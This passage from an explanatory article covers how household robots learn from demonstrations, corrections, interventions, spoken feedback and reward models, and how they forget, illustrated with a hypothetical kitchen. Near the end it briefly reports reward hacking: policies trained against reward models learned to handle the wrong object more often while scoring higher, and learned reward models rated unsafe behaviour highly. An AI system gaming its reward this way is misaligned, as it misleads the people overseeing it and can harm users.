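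Recomputing the scale for each new task causes forgetting. An output of 0.5 that used to turn the joint by half a degree now turns it by 5 degrees, so the robot does old chores wrong unless the network relearns them. Hong and colleagues also tried this, and scores on old tasks fell by 22.7 points on average despite replay. Setting the scale once, from eight general arm movements recorded before the first task, worked much better, with final averages between 92.7 and 98.4 in all four task sequences.

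Ruth and Sam won't teach their robot chores in whatever order suits its training, so a method for homes has to work in any order. Simulated results may overstate how well methods do this. Zhu and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues, among others, for computing the scale from all the tasks in advance, which a robot in a home can't do.

Order also mattered when Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks. The second arm stays still in one-armed recordings, so training on them taught the robot to keep it still and weakened its two-armed skills. The researchers raised the share of replay to 30% of batches and drew two-armed demonstrations twice as often as one-armed ones. The average loss over ten tasks was then only 2.7 points. Without such a correction, a robot that spends months learning one-handed chores could forget how to lift a full pan with both hands.

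### Reinforcement learning without replay

The experiments so far trained robots by imitation. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task itself and gets a reward when it succeeds, seems to cause less forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA this way on three LIBERO sets, one task at a time, with LoRA and no replay. Final success rates were 81.2%, 93.2% and 89.8%. The forgetting scores were 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 points, where a positive score means forgetting. With elastic weight consolidation, the model forgot about as little but learned less, reaching a final success rate of 66.1% on the first set.

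Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of the pretrained model, LoRA and learning from the robot's own attempts. Removing any one of these significantly increased forgetting. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also used it when training π0 by imitation, and without replay the model forgot most of its old tasks.

Learning from its own attempts may help a robot retain old chores because it mainly strengthens movements the robot already makes some of the time, so the policy changes less. A result from models that work with pictures and text fits this explanation. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that answers with the same reward can differ a lot in how far they depart from the previous policy, and that larger departures go with more forgetting.

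Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that vision-language models still forget catastrophically when they learn a series of tasks this way. Neither study tested robots.

The model in Hu and colleagues' experiments was also partly familiar with the tasks. Before this training, it succeeded in 57%, 56% and 83% of attempts on the three sets. A robot that has never pressed a plunger will seldom manage it by accident, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. In Ruth's kitchen, each failed attempt could also break glass and spill hot coffee.

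LifeLong-RFT, another method in Nguyen and colleagues' survey, avoids this problem by comparing the model's proposed movements with an expert's demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to try anything out during training. This looks more practical for a household than trial and error. With ten demonstrations per new task, LifeLong-RFT scored 15.1 to 35.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a measure that combines learning and retention.

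### When a robot should forget

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a physical robot needs to forget some things, such as the calibration of a part that someone has since replaced. A household robot also needs to forget outdated habits, such as putting glass in the blue bin when it now belongs in the green one. If the habit is stored as a note in the preference memory, it is easy to change. But if Sam taught it by demonstration, it is in the robot's weights, and the demonstrations may still be in its replay store.

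Suppose the store holds equal numbers of recordings for four old chores, including putting glass in the blue bin. Sam demonstrates putting glass in the green bin instead, and the robot trains on his new recordings, with one batch in five drawn from the store. Green-bin recordings then make up 80% of the training data and blue-bin recordings 5%. Both sets show the same scene and request, so imitation training pushes the policy towards the proportions in the data. The robot would choose the blue bin about 6% of the time (5 ÷ 85), which Sam might hardly notice.

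The next month, the robot learns to use the cafetière. Putting bottles in the green bin is now an old chore too, and the store gives each old chore the same amount of space. Recordings of the two bins are therefore equally common in the new training data, which pushes the policy towards choosing each bin half the time. Learning to make coffee could cause the robot to start putting Sam's bottles in the blue bin again.

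A weight penalty can also preserve the old habit, since it protects the weights that led the robot to put bottles in the blue bin. The usual measures don't catch this problem, because if the test still counts the blue bin as correct, a robot that has switched completely to the green one appears to have forgotten a chore.

If the habit has its own module, the robot can delete that module. With replay, it has to delete every recording of the blue bin or relabel each one with the right bin. Someone still has to tell it which recordings are out of date.

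## What each kind of human feedback tells a robot

Sam can teach the robot the new rule for glass in several ways. He can carry a bottle to the green bin while the robot's cameras record him. He can push its arm away from the blue bin, or take over the controls and steer the bottle into the green one. He can say "glass goes in the green bin now". He can also stay seated and use his phone to pick the better of two video clips or give the morning's tidying two stars out of five. The robot learns something different from each method, and some are much harder for Ruth than for Sam.

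| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot can infer | How much it learns at once | Effort for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Does the chore, or moves the robot through it | One acceptable way to do it | A movement for each of thousands of moments | Very high, or impossible |
| Physical correction | Pushes or pulls the arm | The new path is better than the planned one | A better path from that point on | High on stiff mornings |
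| Intervention | Stops the robot or takes over | Something was going wrong, and how to recover | One recovery, plus its timing | High, because she has to keep watching |
| Spoken correction | Says what was wrong | What matters to her, and sometimes why | A rule for many situations | Low, unless her voice is faint |
| Comparison | Picks one of two behaviours | Which one scores higher | At most 1 bit | Low per answer, but the robot needs many |
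| Rating | Gives a score | Roughly how good the whole job was | At most 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | Very low |

(One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

### Demonstrations

A two-minute recording of Sam making tea, at 30 pictures a second, gives the robot 3,600 pictures, each paired with a movement to imitate. But the recording doesn't show why he moved as he did. If he carries the cup in a wide arc across the table, he could be avoiding the laptop, the cat or a wobbly table leaf, and all three explanations fit equally well. The robot could rule some out if he repeated the task with the laptop somewhere else, but that means more work for him.

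*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues), a paper on robots that ordinary people can teach, lists other drawbacks of demonstrations: they cover few situations, they can be a nuisance to give, and the teacher has to be able to do the task. Ruth therefore can't demonstrate most of the chores she needs help with.

*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's overview of his group's work, describes HAND, one of the newer methods that make demonstrating easier. The person does the task once with a bare hand in front of a camera. A program traces the hand's path, searches a store of old robot recordings for stretches with a similar path and similar objects, and trains a small LoRA module on them. A real robot arm learned long tasks this way in under four minutes, and recording a demonstration was about five times as fast as operating the robot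 remotely. But the method depends on the store containing something similar, so if no recording shows a robot pressing a plunger, filming Sam's hand on the cafetière will probably not help much.

### Comparisons and ratings

For a comparison, the robot shows or proposes two options and Ruth picks one. To learn from her choice, it can use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula given earlier for reward models, in which the chance of picking an option grows with its lead in score. After each answer, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. In the notation of Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, ω stands for one possible set of preferences, and

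new belief in ω ∝ P(answer | ω) × old belief in ω.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about Ruth's breakfast, and initially gives each a 50% probability. Either tea scores 1 point more than coffee, or coffee scores 1 point more than tea. With a gap of 1, Ruth picks the drink she prefers 73% of the time and the other 27% of the time, perhaps because she misheard the question. She is therefore 2.7 times as likely to answer "tea" if she prefers tea as if she prefers coffee (0.73 ÷ 0.27), so each "tea" answer multiplies the robot's odds that she prefers tea by 2.7. One such answer raises the probability that she prefers tea to 73%, two raise it to 88% and three to 95%. An answer of "coffee" cancels one answer of "tea".

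At this error rate, each answer carries only about 0.16 bits on average. Bıyık similarly writes that feedback that is easy to give provides little information at a time, so the robot may need many more rounds of it than demonstrations.

Rankings provide more information per question. Dennler and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. If the mug with the lid scores 2 for Ruth, the china cup 1 and a plain glass 0, she has a 67% chance of picking the mug first and then a 73% chance of picking the cup over the glass, so she will rank them in that order 49% of the time.

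The robot can also ask fewer questions by choosing them well. Bıyık's group has the robot ask the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, and reports that this made learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. A good question offers options that the robot scores about equally but that Ruth can easily tell apart. Dennler and colleagues noticed that once the robot knows a person's taste well, such options tend to be ones the person doesn't much like. The person then sees no progress, even though the robot's estimate keeps improving. Their method therefore proposes options near the robot's current best guess, spread out enough to look different. In their experiments, people taught one robot to hand over objects and another to make expressive gestures, and preferred this method to the alternatives.

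A rating is even easier to give, but harder to interpret. Two stars for breakfast don't show whether the tea was cold or the toast was burnt. Baraka and colleagues add that ratings can be biased and can depend on how closely the person was paying attention. If Ruth politely gives four stars every day, the robot learns nothing from her ratings. But if she dislikes both tea and coffee, she can show this by giving each one star. No number of comparisons between the two would reveal it, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their scores.

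### Discounting old answers

The update above assumes that Ruth's preference stays the same. Suppose she has answered "tea" six times and then starts to prefer coffee. Each "coffee" cancels one "tea", so the robot needs at least six more answers to return to 50%. Ruth still picks the drink she likes less 27% of the time, so the robot will usually have to ask more often than that, 13 times on average.

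One remedy is to give old answers less weight. The last column of this table uses a discount factor of 0.7, so each answer loses 30% of its remaining weight whenever a new one arrives.

| Answers so far | Belief in tea, all answers equal | Belief in tea, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Six teas | 99.8% | 95% |
| Then one coffee | 99.3% | 74% |
| Then a second coffee | 98% | 44% |
| Then a third coffee | 95% | 23% |
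| After six coffees | 50% | 7% |

With the discount, two contrary answers in a row outweigh all the earlier ones, even if Ruth has asked for tea for years, because the discounted weights never add up to more than 3.3 answers. But two mistaken answers in a row have the same effect, and any two successive answers are both mistaken about 7% of the time (0.27 × 0.27). If the robot asks every morning for a month, it should expect about two such pairs, and each could make it bring coffee to someone who still prefers tea.

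With a gentler discount of 0.9, the robot needs four contrary answers after the six teas before it switches. Four mistakes in a row happen only 0.5% of the time, but the robot also takes longer to adapt when Ruth really does want coffee. (AdaHome's weights shrink at almost the same rate per day, and it also switched after the fourth coffee in the earlier example.) Any discount factor that helps the robot adapt faster also makes it easier to mislead. The right factor also depends on the preference. Ruth's choice of drink may change in a month, while evidence of a nut allergy shouldn't fade at all.

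### Physical corrections

If Ruth pushes the robot's arm to the left as it sets down her cup, she shows it a new path. That path may not be her ideal, since on a stiff morning she may have pushed just far enough to keep the cup off her sleeve. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) therefore treats a correction as a comparison, in which the person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned.

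They tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They trained a network to score the robot's behaviour and checked whether the scores revealed where each person wanted the object to go. When they compared the two paths as wholes, the average mismatch between the guessed and true goals was 0.70, where 0 is perfect. When they divided each path into 30 points and compared the points in pairs, the mismatch fell to 0.07. A person often corrects only part of a movement, and an average over the whole path can hide this.

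The robot can only explain a push in terms of what it tracks. If it tracks only its speed and its height above the table, and Ruth pushes the arm away from the cat, it may conclude that she wants her cup carried higher. Bobu and colleagues, cited by Wang and Fitzgerald, have the robot estimate how well its current model explains a correction. A robot could use that estimate to ask Ruth about a push it can't explain.

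### Interventions and Sirius

In an intervention, a person stops the robot or takes over while it acts. A takeover gives the robot a demonstration in a situation that its own mistakes led to, which is the kind of data DAgger was designed to collect. It is also a sign that the robot's actions just before the takeover may have been wrong.

Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built for robot arms, uses both kinds of information. An operator watches the robot work and takes over when it makes a mistake or seems about to. The system then trains a new policy on all the recordings while the robot keeps working with the current one. It sorts the recorded moments into four classes and gives each class c the weight

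w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's share of the recordings and P*(c) the share it should have in training. The loss is the imitation loss from before, with each term multiplied by its weight. The shares of the recordings below are invented, but the rules for the training shares are those of Sirius.

| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
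| Robot acting alone | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| The 15 steps before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Fifteen steps last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The robot probably made its mistake during those two seconds, and with ordinary imitation it would learn to repeat the mistake. Takeovers get a high weight because they are rare and show what to do in difficult situations.

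The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, including hanging a tool on a hook, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds, they report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. Removing any of the special weights made the policy worse. When they limited the memory to 500 recordings, discarding those with the fewest takeovers worked best. It performed at least as well as keeping every recording, and training converged twice as fast.

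The real-robot results come from 32 trials per method, with one training run each and a single operator per task. The operator had to watch the whole time. With that help, the robot completed every task, but it might save Sam little time if he has to watch it make the whole breakfast.

Takeovers don't always improve on what the robot was doing, either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote operation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a robot should treat a takeover as useful advice that may be wrong.

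### Late interventions and silence

Sirius's two-second window suits an attentive operator. If Sam is reading a newspaper and grabs the controls only when the cup is already tipping, the robot learns how to save a tipping cup but not how to keep it level.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delayed interventions with a simulated humanoid, using a program in place of the human expert. With equal amounts of data, the policy's average reward was 4,165 when interventions were prompt, 3,714 when they were moderately late and 3,343 when they were very late.

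They also developed a method that accounts for the delay. After each intervention, the expert rates how late it was, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent a crash). The method uses these ratings to estimate which earlier actions were bad. In a simulated motorway task with human experts, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that learns only from the takeovers. With rougher ratings, the figure was 58%. At a simulated junction, the improvement was smaller, from 45% to 40%. The expert doesn't have to give the ratings immediately, so a household robot could ask Sam in the evening how late he had intervened.

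If a person is watching and does nothing, that is information too. MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), assumes that people weigh the benefit of stepping in against the trouble it causes them. In a simplified form of the model, with one action on each side,

P(intervention) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(robot's expected action) − c),

where Q is how good the person thinks an action is, c is the cost of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If someone could easily have stepped in and didn't, the robot's action was probably acceptable.

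Ruth's silence is weaker evidence of approval than Sam's. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability that its grip on the cup is wrong, and a wrong grip is 1 point worse than the one the person wants. For Sam, the effort of stepping in is equivalent to losing 0.5 points. If he watches silently, the probability that the grip is wrong falls to 31%. For Ruth, on a morning when she can hardly get up, the effort is equivalent to losing 2 points, and her silence lowers the probability only to 46%. A robot that assumed the same effort for both would mistake silence caused by Ruth's stiffness for approval.

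Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE considers only the current moment, although people often wait to see whether the robot will recover. MILE also assumes that people can predict what the robot will do. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) confirms that people decide whether to intervene based on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current state.

Wang and Fitzgerald included this history by assuming that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they step in. A model trained on this assumption predicted the time of the next correction to within about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for a model trained point by point on the corrected paths. The paths were better than timing for working out the goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* likewise found that timing added little about what people wanted from the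 task. Many of its participants grabbed the arm late and near the goal, so where they grabbed it already showed where they wanted it to go. Timing seems most useful for learning how much a person will tolerate. Neither study used its results to train a robot, so it is still unclear whether people would need to correct a robot less often if it learned from timing.

### Spoken corrections and FLEX

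Ruth can correct the robot by speaking even when she can't move its arm, and she can explain why. Bıyık's group found that teaching a robot through remarks, such as a request for larger slices, took users about half as long as comparing behaviours, because they had to watch only one behaviour before commenting. The robot can also learn from what Ruth doesn't mention. If she complains that the tea is too hot but says nothing about the cup, the cup is probably fine.

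FLEX, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces, uses language to decide what the robot should pay attention to. The robot scores a movement as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from the laptop or its height above the table. Language corrections change the list of features, and demonstrations set the weights. Suppose a person writes that the robot shouldn't spill coffee on her laptop. A language model then takes three steps:

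1. It adds distance from the laptop to the list if nothing there covers it.
2. It generalises the feature where that makes sense, here to all electronic devices.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

In a simple simulated test that required all three steps, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list and removed features scored 0.83. A language model that rewrote the list in one go scored 0.78.

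The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm three sequences of five corrections each, one while it carried coffee, one with a lit candle and one with a bowling ball. The objects around the arm changed after each correction. FLEX learned the right behaviour after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. But the underlying preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, stayed the same throughout each sequence, so the experiment tested whether new corrections undo what the robot learned from earlier ones, but not whether it can adapt when a person's preferences change.

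In the user study, 12 participants, five of them new to robots, each typed corrections until the arm's path matched a goal the researchers set, so they weren't expressing their own wishes. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the competing methods made it move erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both competing methods for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. The researchers then combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences by the end of each sequence.

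The researchers say that FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but struggles with personal or counterintuitive ones, because it relies on a language model's common sense. If Ruth says "not that cup, it was my mother's", the model might apply this to all old china, although Ruth drinks from other old cups every day. FLEX also ignores how strongly a person feels. Once the robot has a feature for distance from the laptop, Ruth's request to stay even further from it doesn't increase that feature's weight.

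### Feeding robots at home

Mealtimes are a demanding test of spoken feedback, because the user may be unable to push the robot away and what she wants can change between bites. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that helps people eat and drink and wipes their mouths. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), users say or type what they would like, and a language model adjusts the robot's behaviour tree, a kind of flow chart that determines what it does and when. For example, Ruth could ask it to wait for a nod before each spoonful. Users can also invent their own gestures to control the robot. An occupational therapist who didn't know the system successfully personalised it in a series of test tasks, and disabled people have used it at home.

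A change to the flow chart, like a note in a preference memory, can take effect at the next spoonful, but the robot can't learn a new movement from either.

Trials over several days remain small. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), Henry Evans, the Californian who can't move his arms or legs, used a two-armed robot to feed himself at home over three days. The robot completed 70 feeding attempts without a detected problem. More recently, another man ate ten meals at home with a different feeding robot over five days. These results show that disabled people can direct a robot through real meals, but the trials were too short to show whether a robot could adapt as a person's tastes or abilities change over months.

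### Remote operators as teachers

A paid remote operator knows how to get a gripper around a cup, but not which cup the resident likes. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) separates these two kinds of knowledge. The resident decides what a good result is, a mediator turns that into something the robot can do, and the robot carries it out and reuses it later.

In one study, 12 people corrected where a robot arm had placed an object in a container. In one version, participants raised an open palm to stop the robot, then talked to a remote operator with more than 200 hours of experience, who steered the arm. In the other, they gave one spoken instruction to a simple program that recognised set phrases such as "3 cm to the right of Object 1". People used fewer words with the program, and it matched the operator's results when the aim was to pack things tightly or loosely, or to keep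 related things together. When the aim was to protect a fragile object, the study did not establish that the two were equally good.

The researchers then rearranged the other objects and had the robot apply the same preference again. It was worse at keeping related things together when it had learned from the program, which stored the preference as a direction and a distance. Five participants found the operator more reliable, three found the program more reliable, and four saw no difference. The participants were university volunteers with an average age of 24, and the objects were identical blocks with labels, so the task was much easier than understanding Ruth's wishes about her kitchen.

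The operator in that study had a resident telling him what she wanted. An operator who loads Ruth's dishwasher or makes her tea while she is asleep has to guess, so the recordings will contain his guesses as well as his skill. Suppose he always takes the mug with the lid because its thick handle is easy to grip. He would take it whether Ruth preferred the mug or the china cup, so his choice isn't evidence of her preference, and the robot's belief should stay at 50%. If the robot treats his choice as hers, three mornings of this will make it 95% sure that she prefers the mug.

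To avoid this, the robot has to record who gave each piece of feedback. It can learn how to hold a cup from the operator's movements, but add a preference to Ruth's notes only when she has expressed it. The operator can also ask her which cup she wants before he starts, and the robot can record her answer under her name.

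## Is the user's feedback the most reliable source of correction?

If the robot records who gave each piece of feedback, it can give Ruth's word more weight than the operator's. The case for trusting her above every other source, human or not, has four premises:

1. What a person wants is a fact about that person, and data about people in general cannot settle it.
2. Feedback given during use concerns the situations that the robot actually meets, whereas a reward model carries the limits of its own training data.
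3. People report their wants accurately enough for a robot to learn from.
4. Those wants are not a product of the robot's own behaviour.

The argument is attractive in moments like those Bıyık describes, when a kitchen robot reaches for the wrong object or is about to spill something and the person next to it instinctively steps in.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true, because premises 1, 3 and 4 are about what people want, while the conclusion covers every correction, including how hard to grip a wet mug. Ruth knows which mug she likes but not how much force the robot's fingers need. She could also be wrong about what she wants, or have picked up her wants from the robot's habits, and then premise 3 or 4 would be false.

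A source of correction can also be unreliable in several ways. It can miss an error, object to something that was fine, or notice an error without showing how to fix it. Ruth may rarely fail in one of these ways but often fail in another.

### Facts about one person

Premise 1 holds when people in the same room, making the same request, would want different things. Some want their pillows flat, for example, and others want them propped up. But when nearly everyone wants the same thing, general data are enough. The robot doesn't need Ruth to tell it that dropping her cup of tea was a mistake.

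Even where people differ, other users' feedback can help the robot interpret hers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, developed a method called PREC for cases where each user gives only a few labels and some of the labels are wrong. It has three steps:

1. From all users' recordings, and without any labels, PREC learns a compact description of the robot's movements.
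2. It sorts the users into a fixed number of groups and fits one reward model to each group's "good" and "bad" labels.
3. It trains one policy for each group.

PREC estimates which group Ruth belongs to by multiplying the probabilities that each group's reward model assigns to her labels. Suppose there are two equally common groups and Ruth has labelled three deliveries of her tea. The first group's model assigns her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second's assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.06, so the probability that she belongs to the first group is 89%. The robot can then use that group's reward model for deliveries she has never labelled.

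Kim and colleagues report that in simulations of walking and running robots with few and noisy labels, PREC served users better than a single shared policy or methods that fit each user separately. So Ruth's feedback combined with that of similar strangers may be a better guide to what she wants than her feedback alone. The experiments didn't involve chores, and if a person's tastes matched no group, the robot would still follow some group's tastes. PREC also needs Ruth's own labels to place her in a group, as premise 1 would predict.

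### What a stated goal is worth in a new situation

Premise 2 favours feedback given on the spot, and inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) helps explain why. This method treats a stated goal as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations she had in mind, not as a complete description of what she wants.

Suppose Ruth looks at a counter covered with plates and mugs and tells the robot to put everything on the counter in the dishwasher. A week later, her hearing aid is lying there too, and a robot that took her instruction literally would wash it.

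With inverse reward design, the robot asks how likely Ruth was to state this goal if her real wants were w. In simplified form,

P(goal g | wants w) ∝ exp(β · V(g, w)),

where V(g, w) is how much a person with wants w would like the result of goal g in the kitchen she was picturing, and β is how carefully she chooses her goals. Say she could have told the robot either to wash what was on the counter or to leave it alone. The result she wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. She then states the goal that suits her 88% of the time. The robot considers three possibilities, all equally likely at first.

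| What Ruth might want | Before she speaks | After she speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on the counter washed | 33% | 47% |
| Only dishes washed | 33% | 47% |
| The counter left alone | 33% | 6% |

Her instruction almost rules out the last possibility, but it doesn't help the robot choose between the other two, because they lead to the same result on a counter that holds only dishes. The robot therefore knows no more about the hearing aid than it did before she spoke. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan cautiously by choosing the option whose worst outcome, across all the wants that still fit, was least bad. A robot that did this in Ruth's kitchen would leave the hearing aid where it was, and it could also ask what to do with it.

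A developer's reward is a stated goal too. Figure's one-inch rule for the corners of a folded towel suits an ordinary rectangular towel but gives little guidance for a round one. If Ruth comments on the round towel in front of her, she has seen a case the developer didn't foresee.

However, this advantage comes from being there at the time. A technician standing in the kitchen would also have it, and Ruth loses it when she is in another room. Her feedback also gets old, so the robot should treat what she said about the counter last week with as much caution as the developer's rule.

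### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

The other half of premise 2 is that reward models are limited by their training data. Most of the recordings available for training them show success, so developers often have to create examples of failure.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this by playing videos backwards. Its reward model predicts from a video what fraction of the task is done. If a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, the correct scores rise from 0.1 to 1. The researchers might play it up to frame 6 and then rewind to frame 4, which looks like the robot putting the cup back down or dropping it. The correct scores for the last three frames are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers also paired videos with the wrong instructions and trained the model to score those at zero.

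Robots then learned new tasks by trial and error, using the reward model's scores. The model had been trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus recordings of other robots. On eight other simulated tasks, policies trained with its scores reached a typical success rate of 79%, about twice the rate achieved with the best rival reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice per task raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Three of these tasks were unfamiliar, such as opening a bin in a cluttered scene.

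Zhang and colleagues also retrained the reward model without parts of its data and measured how well its scores ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. The correlation was 0.82 with all the data, 0.76 without recordings of other robots, and 0.18 without demonstrations from the place where the robot was working. This supports premise 2, since a reward model with no local data could hardly tell success from failure. But the local data were ordinary demonstrations, which an installer could record in a day without asking Ruth's opinion.

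ReWiND doesn't fully replace a person, either. Someone had to put the objects back after each attempt and tell the robot when it had succeeded. The model also gave poor scores to a correct demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because its recordings of other robots included no two-armed work.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges of finished robot tasks. Each model scored videos of the tasks from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and people had checked the correct scores for all 2,831 test cases. The researchers' own larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google built for robotics, at 0.91. On one set of two-armed tasks, though, the same model was off by 1.39 points. Newer general models have since appeared.

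Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't carried out. When they left these examples out of the training data for their smaller model, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. The error hardly changed on the one test set that resembled the real failures still in the training data. The model could judge the kinds of failure it had learned from and little else, much as premise 2 claims.

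A robot arm then practised two tasks it hadn't trained on, with rewards from different sources. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's feedback gave the best results, but the difference between 15 successes in 20 and 10 could be due to chance. The gap between the person and Gemini is too large to be chance. This is one of the few direct comparisons between human feedback and a reward model on a real robot. However, the person was a labeller who marked whether the toy had reached the towel, which any sighted adult could do. The test therefore shows the value of accurate judgement, but not whether it matters that the judgement comes from the robot's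 user.

### Success detectors

A success detector has a simpler output than most reward models because it indicates only whether the robot completed the task. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, adapted a model for this using about 52,600 recorded attempts. The model takes the instruction, ten pictures from the attempt and the last picture from any extra cameras, and outputs a probability of success.

The detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on a type of robot arm that was well represented in its training. On robots and laboratories missing from that training, the figure was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen had started from. The extra training improved the detector only on familiar robots. Its predicted probabilities also became less reliable on new robots, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates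 grew from about 3 percentage points to 15.

Suppose Ruth's robot attempts 100 chores and fails at 20, and its detector is equally accurate on successes and failures. At 95.2% accuracy, it would catch 19 of the failures and wrongly flag about 4 of the successes. At 78.2%, it would catch about 16 failures and wrongly flag about 17 successes, so more than half of its alarms would be false. People can't judge some clips either. Chen's human labeller found 65 of 200 videos from hobbyists and other users too ambiguous to mark as success or failure.

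### Setbacks and wrong placements

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, in which 27 evaluators, including general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, were run on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Unlike the manufactured failures above, the failures in these videos happened while the robots were running learned policies.

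The best evaluators judged finished attempts fairly well. When some attempts at a task were more complete than others, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other evaluators gave the most complete one the highest score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. But all 27 evaluators were poor at noticing when a robot lost progress, for example by dropping something it had picked up. When shown the whole sequence of pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of these setbacks, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When shown two pictures at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of those it reported were real.

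How well the general models detected setbacks also depended on the kind of mistake. After a drop, they caught setbacks much more often than they would have by raising the same number of alarms at random. When the robot had put something in the wrong place, they did barely better than random. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. A robot that carries a bottle smoothly to the wrong bin might score well for most of the trip.

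None of the evaluators could report that a camera view was insufficient. Most of the evaluators that compared two pictures at a time reported progress even when the view showed nothing of the task. An advantage of asking Ruth is that she can say she didn't see what happened.

Training a policy against a reward model can make the reward model's blind spots worse. Liang and colleagues cite CriticHack, a study in which such training could raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. They also cite tests on a real robot in which learned reward models gave high scores to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected.

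### A dropped cup, a badly folded towel and the wrong tea

Recognizing these three mistakes takes different kinds of knowledge. Anyone can see that a cup has fallen. Nearly everyone would say a towel with a corner hanging out is badly folded, but a towel folded neatly in half is wrong only because Ruth wants it in thirds to fit a narrow shelf. The wrong tea may be well made, so recognizing that mistake requires knowing which tea was wanted.

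| Source | Dropped cup | Badly folded towel | Wrong tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force and contact sensors | Detect the loss of weight at once, but not a cup that falls after the robot lets go | Miss it | Miss it |
| The robot's success detector | Detects it if a camera shows the cup | Detects an obvious mess, but not a neat fold of the wrong kind | Misses it unless the instruction names the tea |
| Reward model | Often gives the attempt a low final score, but may miss the moment of the fall | Can score how far the fold has got, by a general standard | Misses it unless the instruction names the tea, and perhaps even then |
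| Other robots' experience | Doesn't detect this drop, but can improve the next grip | Teaches the usual ways to fold | Suggests what most people drink |
| Ruth | Detects it if she sees or hears it, but can't say which grip would have held | Detects it when she looks at the shelf | Detects it at the first sip |

A full mug weighs about half a kilogram, so when it slips, the load on the robot's wrist falls by about 5 newtons. A force sensor registers this within milliseconds, even in the dark. But the load falls in the same way when the robot sets the mug down properly. If the robot lets go too near the edge of the table, the force reading looks normal and only a camera can show whether the mug then fell. Neither sensor would help much in distinguishing Earl Grey from English Breakfast, because they weigh the same and look much alike in a mug.

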